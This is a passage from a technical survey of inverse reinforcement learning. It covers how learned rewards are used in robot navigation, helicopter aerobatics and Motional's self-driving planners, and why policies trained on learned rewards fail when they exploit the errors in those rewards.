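*Learning for Autonomous Navigation* (Bagnell, Bradley and colleagues, 2010) describes Crusher's task as travelling safely and as quickly as possible between waypoints 0.2 to 2 kilometres apart. In *High Performance Outdoor Navigation from Overhead Data using Imitation Learning* (2008), Silver, Bagnell and Stentz learned costs from overhead data and tested them over more than 300 kilometres of autonomous driving. A robot could not cover that distance with badly wrong costs for common terrain. But the distance driven is weak evidence about rare terrain, and it doesn't show whether the costs match what the expert cares about.

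When Crusher drove over something it should have avoided, the cost function was only one possible cause. Silver and colleagues point out that engineers often can't tell whether a failure came from perception, planning or the costs that connect them. That difficulty affects the evidence both for and against the theorems.

### Helicopter aerobatics

The most impressive flights by autonomous helicopters, an often-cited success of IRL, did not depend on an inferred reward function. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (2006), Abbeel, Coates and colleagues used a pilot's flights to help find a model of the dynamics and a reward function, and their helicopter performed flips, rolls and two kinds of funnel. For the more ambitious flights in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (2010), Abbeel, Coates and Ng learned the path the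 pilot meant to fly, then chose a reward function themselves that penalised straying from that path and changing the controls abruptly.

The pilot flew each manoeuvre about ten times, and the researchers kept the best five or so. Their algorithm treated each flight as a noisy attempt at the same hidden path, flown at a slightly different speed. It aligned the flights in time and estimated a path that fitted them all and that the helicopter could fly.

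This recovers the pilot's intention only if his errors vary. If he drifted two metres to the left in every flip, the algorithm would treat the drift as intended. The researchers guarded against this by specifying in the algorithm that a good flip stays in one place and a loop lies in a vertical plane. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, this is a normative assumption, because it determines which parts of the pilot's behaviour count as mistakes. It is easy to supply for aerobatics, where people agree on what a good loop looks like.

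Modelling the helicopter's dynamics took more work than learning the reward. A first model, fitted to 20 minutes of flight data, left out the effect of the air that the helicopter stirred up, so its predictions of vertical acceleration were sometimes wrong by as much as three times the acceleration due to gravity. Once the researchers had aligned the flights in time, they could see where in each manoeuvre the model was wrong and correct it there. Corrections from autonomous flights reduced the helicopter's typical distance from the intended path in one airshow from 3.29 to 1.75 metres, and the pilot agreed that the computer flew better than he could.

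Abbeel and colleagues found that many different reward functions worked well, probably because the helicopter could follow the learned path very closely. If it can follow a path exactly, the penalty for straying is zero however the reward weights height against sideways position, so all of these reward functions favour the same flight. The helicopter often could not follow hand-drawn paths this closely. When it has to stray from the path, the weights determine which errors it accepts.

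The table lists what the engineers assumed in each case.

| | Google Maps | Crusher | Helicopter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from demonstrations | Cost of each road segment | Cost of each patch of ground | Intended path and corrections to the dynamics |
| Features | Travel time, road type and similar, plus an adjustment for each segment | Whatever the sensors report about the ground | Distance from the path and changes to the controls, chosen by engineers |
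| Dynamics | Taken from the map, with certain outcomes | Certain outcomes in the planner | Physical model fitted to flight data |
| Demonstrators | App users, without the odd trips | Experts, with allowance for imperfect driving | One expert pilot's better flights |
| Deployment | New destinations on the same roads, with a driver who can refuse | New ground with familiar kinds of terrain | Practised manoeuvres, with a safety pilot |
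| Measure of success | Agreement with recorded routes | Autonomous driving in the field | Distance from the path and the pilot's opinion |

### Do recent robots rely on the same assumptions?

Many robotics researchers have since moved away from separate reward functions and planners. Gammelli and colleagues describe a shift towards single models that turn camera images and other sensor data directly into actions. A model trained purely to copy actions has no inferred reward that could be wrong, but it can't search for the best way to a new place, as the route planner could.

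Researchers who still have robots learn rewards from demonstrations keep much of the older setup. Merker and colleagues gave their robot arm a short list of named features and had demonstrators work on an assigned task, although they did not assume that the demonstrators paid attention to every feature.

Ghanem, Howell and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a neural network to represent an opponent's cost function, so nobody has to choose in advance which features matter. Their algorithm updates its estimate of the opponent's goals after each observed step instead of waiting for a complete set of demonstrations. It still assumes that the opponent acts almost optimally apart from random variation, and the analysis requires costs to be bounded.

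Ghanem and colleagues report better results than several leading IRL methods, but in simulated benchmarks rather than on a working robot. The intended uses include cybersecurity and military planning, where the assumption about the demonstrator is much harder to defend than for a taxi driver. An opponent who suspects someone is inferring his goals has good reason to take a misleading route.

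## What do self-driving planners assume when they learn from human drivers?

Engineers have used IRL to control real cars in traffic, where a passenger can't ignore how the car brakes the way a driver can ignore a suggested route. They gave the learned reward a much smaller role than it has in a route planner. The self-driving car company Motional has published two such planners in enough detail to trace what the engineers assumed at each step.

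*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington et al., 2022) introduced DriveIRL, which it describes as the first learning-based planner to drive a car in dense city traffic using IRL. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee et al., 2025) kept most of DriveIRL's design but replaced the part that proposes what the car could do. All the authors worked at Motional, so every result for the two planners comes from their developer.

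### From a traffic scene to a single movement

Other software turns the sensor readings into a description of the scene, including the lanes, the traffic lights, and the position and speed of nearby vehicles. The planner first predicts where other road users will go. DriveIRL originally used simple formulas for this. TreeIRL uses a neural network and keeps only the most likely prediction for each vehicle. Its search assumes that other drivers won't react to what the car does.

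A generator then proposes candidate trajectories, which are plans for the car's position and speed over the next few seconds. DriveIRL's generator applies a fixed range of accelerations along the lane, from braking hard at 5 m/s² to speeding up at 1.5 m/s², and usually produces 50 to 150 candidates. A neural network scores each candidate, and the car follows the highest-scoring one until a new plan replaces it a fraction of a second later.

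The network learns its scores with the same maximum entropy formula that Ziebart and colleagues used for taxi routes, but it compares each plan only with the other candidates in the scene, not with every route to a destination. Training raises the probability of the candidate closest to what a human driver did.

Tomov and colleagues found that most of DriveIRL's candidate plans were wrong for most scenes, and sometimes all of them were. In TreeIRL, a Monte Carlo tree search proposes the candidates instead. It plans up to eight seconds ahead in half-second steps, with five possible changes in acceleration at each step, which gives 5¹⁶, or about 150 billion, possible sequences. The search runs 400 simulations, returning more often to the opening steps that have done well so far, and passes about 100 plans to the scorer.

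The search scores each plan with a hand-written reward that penalises collisions, small gaps, rough driving and departures from the speed limit. The penalty is 250 units before scaling for hitting a stationary car at 5 m/s, and 0.2 per step for changing acceleration at the fastest allowed rate. Writing such rewards by hand is normal. Li, Jin and colleagues (2025) report in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* that engineers usually design rewards for following traffic around quantities such as the desired speed.

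TreeIRL therefore has two standards for a good plan. The hand-written reward largely determines which candidates reach the scorer, and the learned score determines which of those is chosen. Tomov and colleagues describe this roughly as using the search for safety and progress, and IRL for comfort.

### Turning human driving into labels

A human driver doesn't choose from a list of a hundred trajectories, so engineers must decide which candidate counts as her choice. DriveIRL uses the candidate with the smallest average distance from her actual path. TreeIRL also compares speeds, weighting differences in speed five times as heavily as distance, and gives later moments exponentially less weight than earlier ones.

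DriveIRL's comfort score in simulation fell from 0.840 to 0.553 when Phan-Minh and colleagues used the human's own path as the label instead of the nearest candidate. They explain that real paths differ systematically from generated ones, and that the car has no human path to choose when it drives itself.

The candidate nearest to what the driver did can also be a crash. Suppose a driver stops one metre behind a lorry, and the two closest candidates stop 1.2 metres further forward and 1.5 metres further back. The first is closer, but it hits the lorry. Both planners exclude such candidates before choosing the label. Without this rule, DriveIRL collided in 3.6% of simulated scenarios instead of 0.1%. The rule makes the normative but uncontroversial assumption that a driver who came close to a lorry did not mean to hit it.

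Learning from a set of candidate trajectories also means assuming that the driver was choosing from that set. If that assumption is wrong, the inferred preferences can be badly distorted. But the car chooses from candidates made by the same generator as in training, so a distortion that depends on the set may do less harm here than it would in a study of what drivers value.

TreeIRL's scorer learned from 1,360 hours of expert driving. Its training puts more weight on the first moments of each recording because drivers sometimes react to things that can't be predicted from the scene, such as a light about to turn green. This works for a car that replans constantly, but it also means that neither the label nor the search accounts for trouble more than a few seconds away, such as a queue that will leave the car stranded across a junction.

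The driving task is also narrow. DriveIRL excludes recordings in which the driver changed lanes or strayed far from the lane. TreeIRL's search controls only speed along the centre of the lane.

### Is the score a reward?

In the theorems, a trajectory's reward is the sum of the rewards at each step. DriveIRL scores whole trajectories, and Phan-Minh and colleagues deliberately avoid assuming that the score is a sum. One of its inputs is the largest jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) anywhere in the plan. If the penalty were that number, a plan would score −3 whether it had one jolt of 3 or two. With a sum over steps, the second jolt would lower the score as much as the first.

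This difference is partly technical. An engineer could recover an ordinary reward by adding the largest jolt so far to the state and penalizing it at the end. It is simpler to treat each planning moment as a single decision, in which the scene is the state and a whole trajectory is the action. The scoring formula is then Boltzmann rationality with one decision, and the theorems apply in their simplest form. Human choices determine the scores in each scene only up to a constant, because adding 10 to every candidate's score leaves all the probabilities the same.

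That constant does no harm as long as the planner only compares candidates within a scene. But if training had added 10 to every candidate's score whenever the car was behind a bus, a planner that added up scores over a long drive, as planners do with rewards, would try to get behind buses. Tomov and colleagues suggest replacing the search's hand-written reward with a learned one in future. The existing scores couldn't be used as that reward without a further assumption to fix the constants.

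The size of score differences is not reliable either. Standard maximum entropy IRL minimises −log P, where P is the probability the model gives the labelled candidate. DriveIRL minimises −(1 − P)² log P, so that scenes the network already predicts well count for less. Suppose there are only two candidates and drivers pick the gentler one 90% of the time. Standard training would give it a probability of 0.9, or a score difference of 2.2. DriveIRL's loss is lowest at a probability of about 0.69, or a score difference of only 0.8. The gentler candidate still scores higher, but an engineer who read the difference as the strength of the preference would underestimate it by almost two thirds.

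DriveIRL's score is best understood as a measure of how human-like a plan is, which is how Tomov and colleagues describe it too. The system is close to behaviour cloning with a fixed set of options. The theorems about transfer and values don't predict that such a system will fail, so its success isn't evidence against them.

### What the candidate set prevents

The planner's total loss, compared with the best possible plan, has two parts:

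(best possible plan − best candidate) + (best candidate − chosen candidate)

Each term is a difference in the plans' true quality. The first depends only on the generator. The second depends on the scorer, but it can't exceed the gap between the best and worst candidates, however wrong the scores are. If the scorer would give a high score to driving along the pavement, that error has no effect, because the generator never proposes it.

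A small set also makes strange scoring errors less likely to matter. Suppose the scorer greatly overrates one plan in a billion. A planner that searched all 150 billion sequences for the highest score would have about 150 such plans to choose from at every moment. If the planner instead drew a random set of 100 plans ten times a second, it would encounter one about once every 280 hours of driving. The actual sets are not random because the search favours sensible plans, so the real risk is probably lower if the errors mostly concern bizarre behaviour.

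Phan-Minh and colleagues measured comfort on six-second plans. Human drivers scored 0.962, the candidates nearest to their paths scored 0.880, and the candidates that DriveIRL chose scored 0.851. So roughly three quarters of the lost comfort came from the limited set of candidates and a quarter from the scorer. The split is approximate because the nearest candidate is not necessarily the most comfortable.

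Engineers can narrow the set further with a safety filter, as one version of DriveIRL does. The filter assumes that every other vehicle brakes at 3.5 m/s², and that the car follows a candidate for one second before braking at 2.5 m/s². It rejects the candidate if the gap ahead would ever fall below 1.5 metres. Suppose the car and a lorry ahead are both travelling at 10 m/s. The lorry stops in 14.3 metres, while the car travels 10 metres in the first second and another 20 while braking. To keep the 1.5-metre gap, the car must start at least 17.2 metres, or 1.7 seconds, behind the lorry, even if its brakes take full effect instantly. The expert drivers followed more closely than 1.7 seconds in 6.2% of the recorded scenarios, so the filter must sometimes reject driving that the scorer learned to imitate.

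These protections depend on good predictions, because a plan that looks safe can be unsafe if another driver does something unexpected. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, warn that leading prediction methods often fall short of what deployment requires. Researchers usually test these methods with perfect sensor data and without the planner that will use them.

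### With and without the search

In its first simulated tests, DriveIRL collided in 0.3% of 3,000 scenarios without the filter and 0.1% with it. The filter lowered the comfort score from 0.830 to 0.815 and the progress score from 0.986 to 0.971. A standard hand-written formula for following traffic collided in 0.5% of scenarios. It scored higher on comfort, at 0.898, but drove much less like a person.

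Tomov and colleagues later compared four planners in simulation and on public roads. "Search alone" uses the best plan from the tree search and ignores the learned score. The first three rows of the table come from 134 simulated scenarios in which another vehicle cuts in abruptly. Comfort depends on whether the car stays within limits taken from human driving, and progress is measured relative to the human driver.

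| | Search alone | DriveIRL | DriveIRL with filter | TreeIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 31% | 34% | 16% | 19% |
| Comfort | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Progress | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Miles driven on the road | 115.8 | 64.3 | 87.9 | 268.4 |
| Miles per safety takeover | 7.7 | 1.4 | 6.8 | 17.9 |
| Miles per complaint of slow driving | None in 115.8 | 5.9 | 2.8 | 134.2 |
| Miles per uncomfortable event | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 2.4 |

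Across all 7,051 scenarios in the same simulator, the four planners had much closer collision rates, at about 1% each. A network that imitated human paths without candidates or a scorer collided in 5% of them.

On the road, the learned score did worst on its own. The safety driver took over from DriveIRL about 45 times in 64 miles. The search, using only its hand-written reward, was much safer, and adding the learned score more than doubled the distance between takeovers. The filter made DriveIRL safer but also slower and less comfortable, perhaps because it left few good candidates to choose from. The learned score was clearly useful, but as one part of a system that could already avoid most crashes.

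Tomov and colleagues also say that the original DriveIRL required several takeovers by the safety driver. In the 2022 road test without the filter, it drove itself for 8.8 miles of an 11-mile route, and the safety driver intervened twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the safety driver took over only where the test rules required it. That drive was too short to establish much, because at the rate of one takeover per 6.8 miles measured later, a 6.9-mile drive would have about a 36% chance of involving no takeovers.

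The 2025 test is larger, but its total of more than 500 autonomous miles around Las Vegas is split among four planners. Tomov and colleagues describe TreeIRL as nearly two orders of magnitude safer than DriveIRL on the road, but its overall takeover rate was only about twelve times lower. The larger ratio holds for takeovers to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead, of which DriveIRL had about 25 and TreeIRL none. If such takeovers happen independently, TreeIRL's record of none in 268 miles is still compatible with a true rate of one every 90 miles.

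Takeovers also depend on the safety driver's judgement. When Tomov and colleagues simulated the same situations, they found that many takeovers had not prevented a collision. They argue that takeovers still reflect how safe a passenger would feel, which seems reasonable, but feeling safe is different from avoiding crashes. The planners also used different software to smooth their plans, so the road results don't isolate the effect of the search.

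### Learning one driver's style

Motional's planners learn a single way of driving, but other researchers have used IRL to learn how drivers differ. Abbeel and Ng trained a simulated car to drive on a motorway in five styles. In 2015, Markus Kuderer, Shilpa Gulati and Wolfram Burgard learned styles from real motorway driving. Their paper, *Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles for Demonstration*, claimed that passengers will be comfortable in a self-driving car only if its style resembles their own, according to lecture slides by Ilievski.

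The researchers choose the features in advance, and IRL finds the weights. Suppose a driver can close a gap in 8 seconds with 4 units of roughness or in 10 seconds with 1 unit, and each unit of roughness bothers her as much as w seconds of delay. She prefers the slower way if 10 + w is less than 8 + 4w, so w must be above 2/3. An engineer can read and question such a weight, but can hardly do that with the 88,700 parameters of DriveIRL's network. But a short list of features may omit something that matters to the driver.

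*A Study on Learning and Simulating Personalized Car-Following Driving Style* (2022) reports that its method reproduced different average levels of acceleration and jerk for two users. This is evidence that the weights captured a difference in behaviour. It doesn't show that either person would want to be driven that way, since someone who brakes late may be slow to notice red lights.

### Other driving systems that learn rewards

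*AI Alignment*, a blog post by Aurora, another self-driving company, describes a "Proposer-Ranker" design that also generates a broad set of possible behaviours before ranking them. This is again the developer's own account. *Inverse RL Scene Dynamics Learning for Nonlinear Predictive Control in Autonomous Vehicles* (Grigorescu and Zaha, 2025) describes a different design, which uses IRL to train a network that estimates the path the car should follow. A conventional controller, with a model of the vehicle and fixed constraints, then works out the steering and speed. Grigorescu and Zaha tested the system on a full-size car on public roads, with support from Elektrobit, the automotive company where they also work.

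*DRIVE* (2025) uses learned constraints to help choose a trajectory, but it was tested on recorded driving and leaves real-time deployment to future work. In Motional's tests, TreeIRL's advantage was small in simulation but large on the road, so results from recordings alone are a poor guide to how such systems would compare in traffic.

Engineers also learn rewards to predict other drivers. *SocialTraj* (2025) infers a single angle for each vehicle, which represents how the driver weighs her own interests against those of others. A wrong angle leads to a wrong prediction, which could still lead the planner to choose a bad action, but the car does not maximise the inferred reward.

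In *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025), Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues at the automotive software company CARIAD and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology went further and trained simulated drivers to maximise a learned reward. A network learns to tell human driving from simulated driving, and the simulated drivers receive more reward the more human their actions look to that network. After ten simulated seconds, 0.65% of these drivers had collided, compared with 10.61% of drivers trained by behaviour cloning. The researchers intend the simulated drivers only for prediction, where they should reproduce tailgating and recklessness if people drive that way. They say a self-driving car needs a safer and more conservative planner.

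In the first version by Konstantinidis and colleagues, the simulated cars drove off the track at once. The network was usually right about which driving was simulated, so the average reward was negative, and leaving the track ended it. With a reward of −1 per step and their discount factor of 0.95, a car that stayed on the road indefinitely would total −20, while one that left after a single step would total −1. They fixed this by adding 5 to the reward at every step. In DriveIRL, adding 5 to every candidate's score would not change the car's choice, because it always has to choose one of them.

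## Why do learned rewards fail when a new policy is trained on them?

Motional's planner compares about a hundred sensible plans at a time, so most errors in its learned score never matter. Training a new policy on a learned reward removes that protection, because the training algorithm searches everything the machine can do for behaviour that scores well. If the reward is far too high for some behaviour, the search will probably end up there.

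The table lists five possible causes of failure when a new policy is trained from scratch on a frozen learned reward, and a test for each.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Poor policy optimisation | Score the new policy and a known good policy under the learned reward | The good policy scores higher, so training should have found something better |
| Wrong behavioural model | Repeat the experiment with a simulated person who follows the assumed model exactly | The failure disappears |
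| Reward class omits something that matters | Fit the same kind of reward function directly to the true reward in every state | Even the best fit trains a bad policy |
| Thin coverage of states | Add data from the states that the new policy visits | The failure shrinks |
| True ambiguity | Replace the recorded sample with the expert's exact policy in every state | The failure remains, and very different rewards fit equally well |

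Errors from a wrong behavioural model or an incomplete reward class also persist even with unlimited data, so the last test is evidence of ambiguity only after the engineer has ruled out both causes. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues point out that the machine may be unable to copy the expert, so the engineer should compare the new policy with one trained on the true reward in the same machine, not with the expert.

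Lazzati and Metelli measure how ambiguous the data are for a given use by the smallest worst-case loss achievable across the rewards that fit. For the commuter's car, this loss was 5.6 minutes once the chance of a jam had risen to 50%, but it is zero at the old odds, because both candidate rewards favour the motorway. Whether a record is too ambiguous therefore depends on what it is used for.

### Rewards that only copy the expert

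Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran the best-known tests of whether a learned reward survives a change in the dynamics. Their method, adversarial IRL (AIRL), trains a policy and a discriminator against each other. The discriminator is a network that estimates the probability that a step came from the expert and not from the learner:

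D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

Here f is a learned score and π is the learner's current policy. The learner trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a | s), the score plus a bonus for unpredictability. Training alternates between the discriminator and the policy until the discriminator does no better than chance. D is then 1/2 everywhere, so exp(f) equals π(a | s). Because π now matches the expert's policy, f is the logarithm of that policy.

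This kind of reward reduces IRL to behaviour cloning. It would reproduce the commuter's choices, but it would still favour the motorway if roadworks blocked it. Konstantinidis and colleagues trained their simulated drivers on an unrestricted reward like this. That does no harm in their case, because they keep the policy and never train a new one on the reward.

Fu and colleagues wanted a reward that an engineer could reuse, so they split the score into parts:

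f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The terms in h have the form of potential shaping and can absorb it. The engineer keeps g, which depends only on the state.

A reward that depends on the action as well as the state can contain hidden shaping that becomes harmful when the environment changes. Suppose a right turn at a junction leads to a street with a potential of 10. With γ = 0.9, shaping adds 9 to the reward for turning right. If the council reroutes the turn into a dead end, the reward for the turn still includes the 9, even though the turn no longer leads to that street. This cannot happen with a reward that depends only on the state, because it attaches no value to the turn itself.

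### What a state-only reward requires

A state-only reward can still contain shaping if every action available in a state leads, on average, to the same potential, because the shaping term is then the same for every action. Fu and colleagues exclude this case with a condition on the dynamics called decomposability. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and the condition holds if chains of these links connect all the states. They argue that if it holds and the true reward also depends only on the state, the learned reward must equal the true one plus a constant.

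The proof assumes that linked states have equal potentials. This follows when each action has a certain outcome, but not when outcomes vary. From home, the commuter can reach a clear motorway, a jam or the back road, so these states are all linked. Yet potentials of 15 for the clear motorway and −60 for the jam average zero at her odds, which matches a potential of zero for the back road. These potentials change her true penalties of 20 for the clear motorway and 60 for the jam into 35 and 0. Both pairs of penalties depend only on the state, so restricting rewards to states doesn't distinguish the true pair from the false one.

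More choices would separate them. With 16 states and four actions in each, comparing the actions gives 16 × 3 = 48 equations for 16 potentials. If the transitions are random, almost certainly only a constant potential satisfies them all. The commuter chooses once between two roads, which gives one equation.

Fu and colleagues' first experiment used random environments of that size, with a reward of 1 for acting in one state. State-only AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant. When the researchers changed the transition probabilities, a new policy trained on this learned reward was optimal. When the learned reward could also depend on the action, the new policy was only slightly better than acting at random.

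That failure clearly came from ambiguity. The larger reward class contained the true reward, the expert followed the assumed behavioural model, the environments were small enough to compute the best policy directly, and the failure disappeared when the ambiguity was removed.

The same restriction helped in two harder tasks. In one, a point had to reach a goal in a maze after the gap in the wall moved from the left to the right. State-only AIRL was the only method that reached the goal consistently, while rewards that depended on the action led the point back to the blocked path. In the other, a simulated four-legged robot had to move forward with its front legs shrunk and disabled. Under the policy trained on the state-only reward, the robot turned to face forward and crawled on its hind legs. This policy scored 130.3 on average over five runs. A policy copied from the intact robot scored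 −58.8, and one trained on the true reward scored 315.5.

The policy trained on the learned reward reached only about 40% of the score possible with the damaged legs. Scoring the better policy under the learned reward would show whether the shortfall came from the reward or from the training.

Restricting rewards to states can also lower performance. In an ordinary imitation test with HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with rewards on states and actions but 891.9 with state-only rewards. The true reward includes a penalty for effort, which a state-only reward cannot express because effort depends on the action. This probably explains at least part of the drop.

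### Is the trouble only in the training?

Later results with AIRL have been mixed. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that rewards from a variant of AIRL helped new policies in Fu and colleagues' test environments. But *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) cites several studies that found poor transfer, and attributes it to variance in training rather than to the method itself.

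Their argument rests on a condition that they describe as both necessary and sufficient for a state-only reward to transfer:

rank(P − I) = (number of states) − 1

P is the matrix of transition probabilities when the expert acts, and I is the identity matrix. The condition holds whenever the expert ends up in the same recurring set of states wherever she starts. The commuter meets this condition if she drives home every evening. Penalties of 20 and 60 still fit her record as well as 35 and 0 do, so the condition can't be sufficient when outcomes are uncertain.

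Zhang and colleagues also prove that the condition almost always holds in very large environments with random transitions. Their basic model lets any state follow any other, whereas in a road network or a robot's body, one step leads only to nearby states. Independently of the theorem, they recommend learning the reward with an algorithm that uses only the current policy's behaviour, for stability, and training the new policy with one that reuses past experience, for efficiency. They report that this combination transfers significantly better, which suggests that poor optimisation caused some of the earlier failures.

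### Retraining in the same environment

A learned reward can also fail when nothing about the environment has changed. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied rewards learned from comparisons. Someone looks at two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one, and the learner fits a reward under the assumption that

P(first clip preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

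where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards in each clip. This is Boltzmann rationality with clips as the options. A policy called the sampler trains on the reward as it develops and supplies new clips. Researchers usually judge the reward by how well the sampler performs. McKinney and colleagues instead froze the reward and trained a fresh policy on it, the relearner.

In HalfCheetah, they trained every reward on 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips and varied how long the sampler trained between rounds of comparisons. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each. Longer sampler training made the samplers better but the relearners worse. With eight million training steps, nearly all the clips showed good running, while one million steps produced clips of every quality. A plausible explanation is that a reward learned from few clips of bad running gives poor guidance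 to a policy that starts out running badly.

The simulated judge followed the assumed formula exactly, and the network could easily express the true reward, so neither a wrong behavioural model nor a limited reward class caused the failure. Thin data coverage is harder to distinguish from poor optimisation, because the frozen reward may still have ranked good running first without guiding an untrained policy towards it.

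*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) reports results in HalfCheetah that distinguish a wrong reward from a failure to optimize the reward. With 780 preference comparisons, the learned reward scored the policy trained on it at 1,608 and a policy trained on the true reward at 1,101. This reward was wrong, because it ranked the worse runner higher. With 52,326 comparisons, the learned reward scored its own policy at 191 and the better one at 816. It ranked the two correctly, but training on it still produced a policy with a true score of 1,237, when 3,447 was possible. The two failures would look similar to a researcher who saw only the final policies.

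McKinney and colleagues' other main experiment rules out poor optimisation as the cause of failure, because the environment was small enough to solve for the relearner's policy directly. The environment was a grid of 400 squares divided by a wall with a narrow gap, and the agent earned reward for staying in the inner half. The samplers mostly stayed there, so little of the data came from the outer half. Some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with scores near zero. The reward networks had assigned high values to outer squares that hardly appeared in the data.

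When the reward was the average of five networks' estimates, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. Suppose the inner squares are worth 10 and 200 unfamiliar outer squares are worth −1. A single network's estimates for the outer squares are typically off by 5. The largest of 200 such errors is usually around 14, so some outer square appears to be worth about 13, and the relearner leaves the inner half to reach it. If the five networks' errors are independent, averaging cuts the typical error to 5/√5, or 2.2, and the largest to about 6, so the best outer square appears to be worth only about 5. Networks trained on much the same data share some of their errors, so the real benefit is probably smaller.

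### Accurate about preferences, wrong about the task

Tien and colleagues also tested learned rewards in tasks with a robot arm. They recorded 324 attempts by policies that ranged from expert to random, and labelled every pair according to the true reward, which gave 52,326 comparisons. The rewards learned from these comparisons predicted preferences between new attempts very accurately, but the policies trained on these rewards mostly failed.

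| Task | Correct predictions of preferences | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward | Learned-reward score of each policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 and 3.4 |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 and 124.0 |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 and 10.3 |

In the last column, the learned reward gives the failing policy the higher score every time, so poor optimisation isn't the explanation.

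In the feeding task, nearly every recorded attempt brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The learned reward favoured a smaller signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance. In front of the face, reducing one also reduces the other. Behind the head, the signed difference is negative, so the learned reward ranks a spoon there above one in the mouth. In the reaching task, fast joint movement happened to correlate slightly with higher reward in the data. The trained arm folded up and spun far faster than in any recorded attempt, so even this slight correlation produced a large score.

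More data helped in the feeding task, where success rose from 5.7% with 780 comparisons to 43.7% with 7,140 and 60.3% with the full set. In the reaching task, the true score was lower with the largest set (−42.7) than with the smallest (−13.3), although the predictions had become more accurate. Ambiguity in the data probably doesn't explain this, because removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the policy and also made the predictions slightly more accurate. The data therefore contained some evidence against the spurious reward.

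A wrong model of the judge's behaviour does not explain these failures either. The simulated judge always picked the better attempt, while the learner assumed it made occasional mistakes. When Tien and colleagues made the judge follow the learner's formula exactly, fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong and predictions on new attempts were at least as accurate as before, but the policies were far worse.

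The experiments also included a clear case of an incomplete reward class. When the reward network's inputs left out what happened to the food, the robot moved the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97.3% when the network had all the relevant information. A policy that also lacked the food information, but was trained on the true reward, succeeded 99% of the time, so the information was essential for learning the reward but not for doing the task.

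Scratching was harder to fix. Adding comparisons, enlarging the network and removing irrelevant inputs all failed. Performance improved greatly only when the researchers added an input recording whether a scratch had just happened. The network could in principle have inferred this from its existing inputs, but it didn't, so the reward was incomplete in much the same way.

### Why a small training error is not enough

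These rewards had small errors on their training data and still produced bad policies. This is possible because the training error and the policy's loss are averages over different situations. Let ε be the average size of the reward's error over the training data. Let D(s, a) be the share of the data with action a in state s, and d(s, a) the discounted share of time that a policy spends on it. If C is the largest ratio of d to D, then for that policy

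|learned value − true value| ≤ Σ d × |error| / (1 − γ) ≤ C × ε / (1 − γ)

The new policy does at least as well under the learned reward as the truly best policy does. Its regret is therefore at most the sum of these errors for the two policies:

Regret ≤ (C_new + C_best) × ε / (1 − γ)

If the data include every action in every state, C is at most one divided by the smallest share, so a small enough training error guarantees a small regret. But no single error threshold works for every data set.

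Suppose the motorway takes 28 minutes, the back road 30 and a farm track 90, and that one in a thousand recorded journeys uses the farm track. The learned reward gives the correct times for both roads but puts the farm track at 20 minutes. Its average error over the recorded journeys is only 70/1,000, or 0.07 minutes. But a car that maximises this reward always takes the farm track, and each trip takes 62 minutes longer than it would on the motorway.

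An average error below 0.062 minutes would have prevented this, because the farm track has to gain 62 minutes relative to the motorway before the car prefers it. If the farm track made up one entry in a million instead of one in a thousand, the average error would have to be a thousand times smaller. A car that maximises the learned reward takes the farm track every morning because the reward is wrong there, whereas a car that chose its road at random would take it one morning in three.

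Tien and colleagues measured this effect using EPIC, the distance between rewards that leaves out the dynamics. In the feeding task, a reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward on the training data (0.136) than one learned from clean labels (0.165). In the situations that trained policies visited, the reward learned from noisy labels was further away (0.164 against 0.130), so an engineer with only the training data would have chosen the worse reward.

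Penalising the policy for leaving the situations in the data made the results worse when Tien and colleagues tried it as a remedy. They used a network to estimate how unusual each situation was, and the policy could then exploit errors in the penalty as well as errors in the reward.

Thin coverage and ambiguity need different remedies. A few hundred more entries about the farm track would correct its value, but an observer could watch any number of ordinary mornings without learning whether the commuter's penalties are 20 and 60 or 35 and 0. The identifiability theorems do not account for thin coverage, since they assume the observer knows what the expert does in every state.

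The distinction is less clear when the data never include some situation. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) mentions CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right. "Run to the right" and "get the coin" explain the play equally well, however many such levels an observer watches. A single level with the coin on the left would help tell them apart.

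### Looking inside a learned reward

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained networks on the true reward for each step of an expert's play, so they did not have to infer preferences or rely on a behavioural model that could be wrong. They then examined which parts of the image affected each network's output and tested the networks on hand-edited images.

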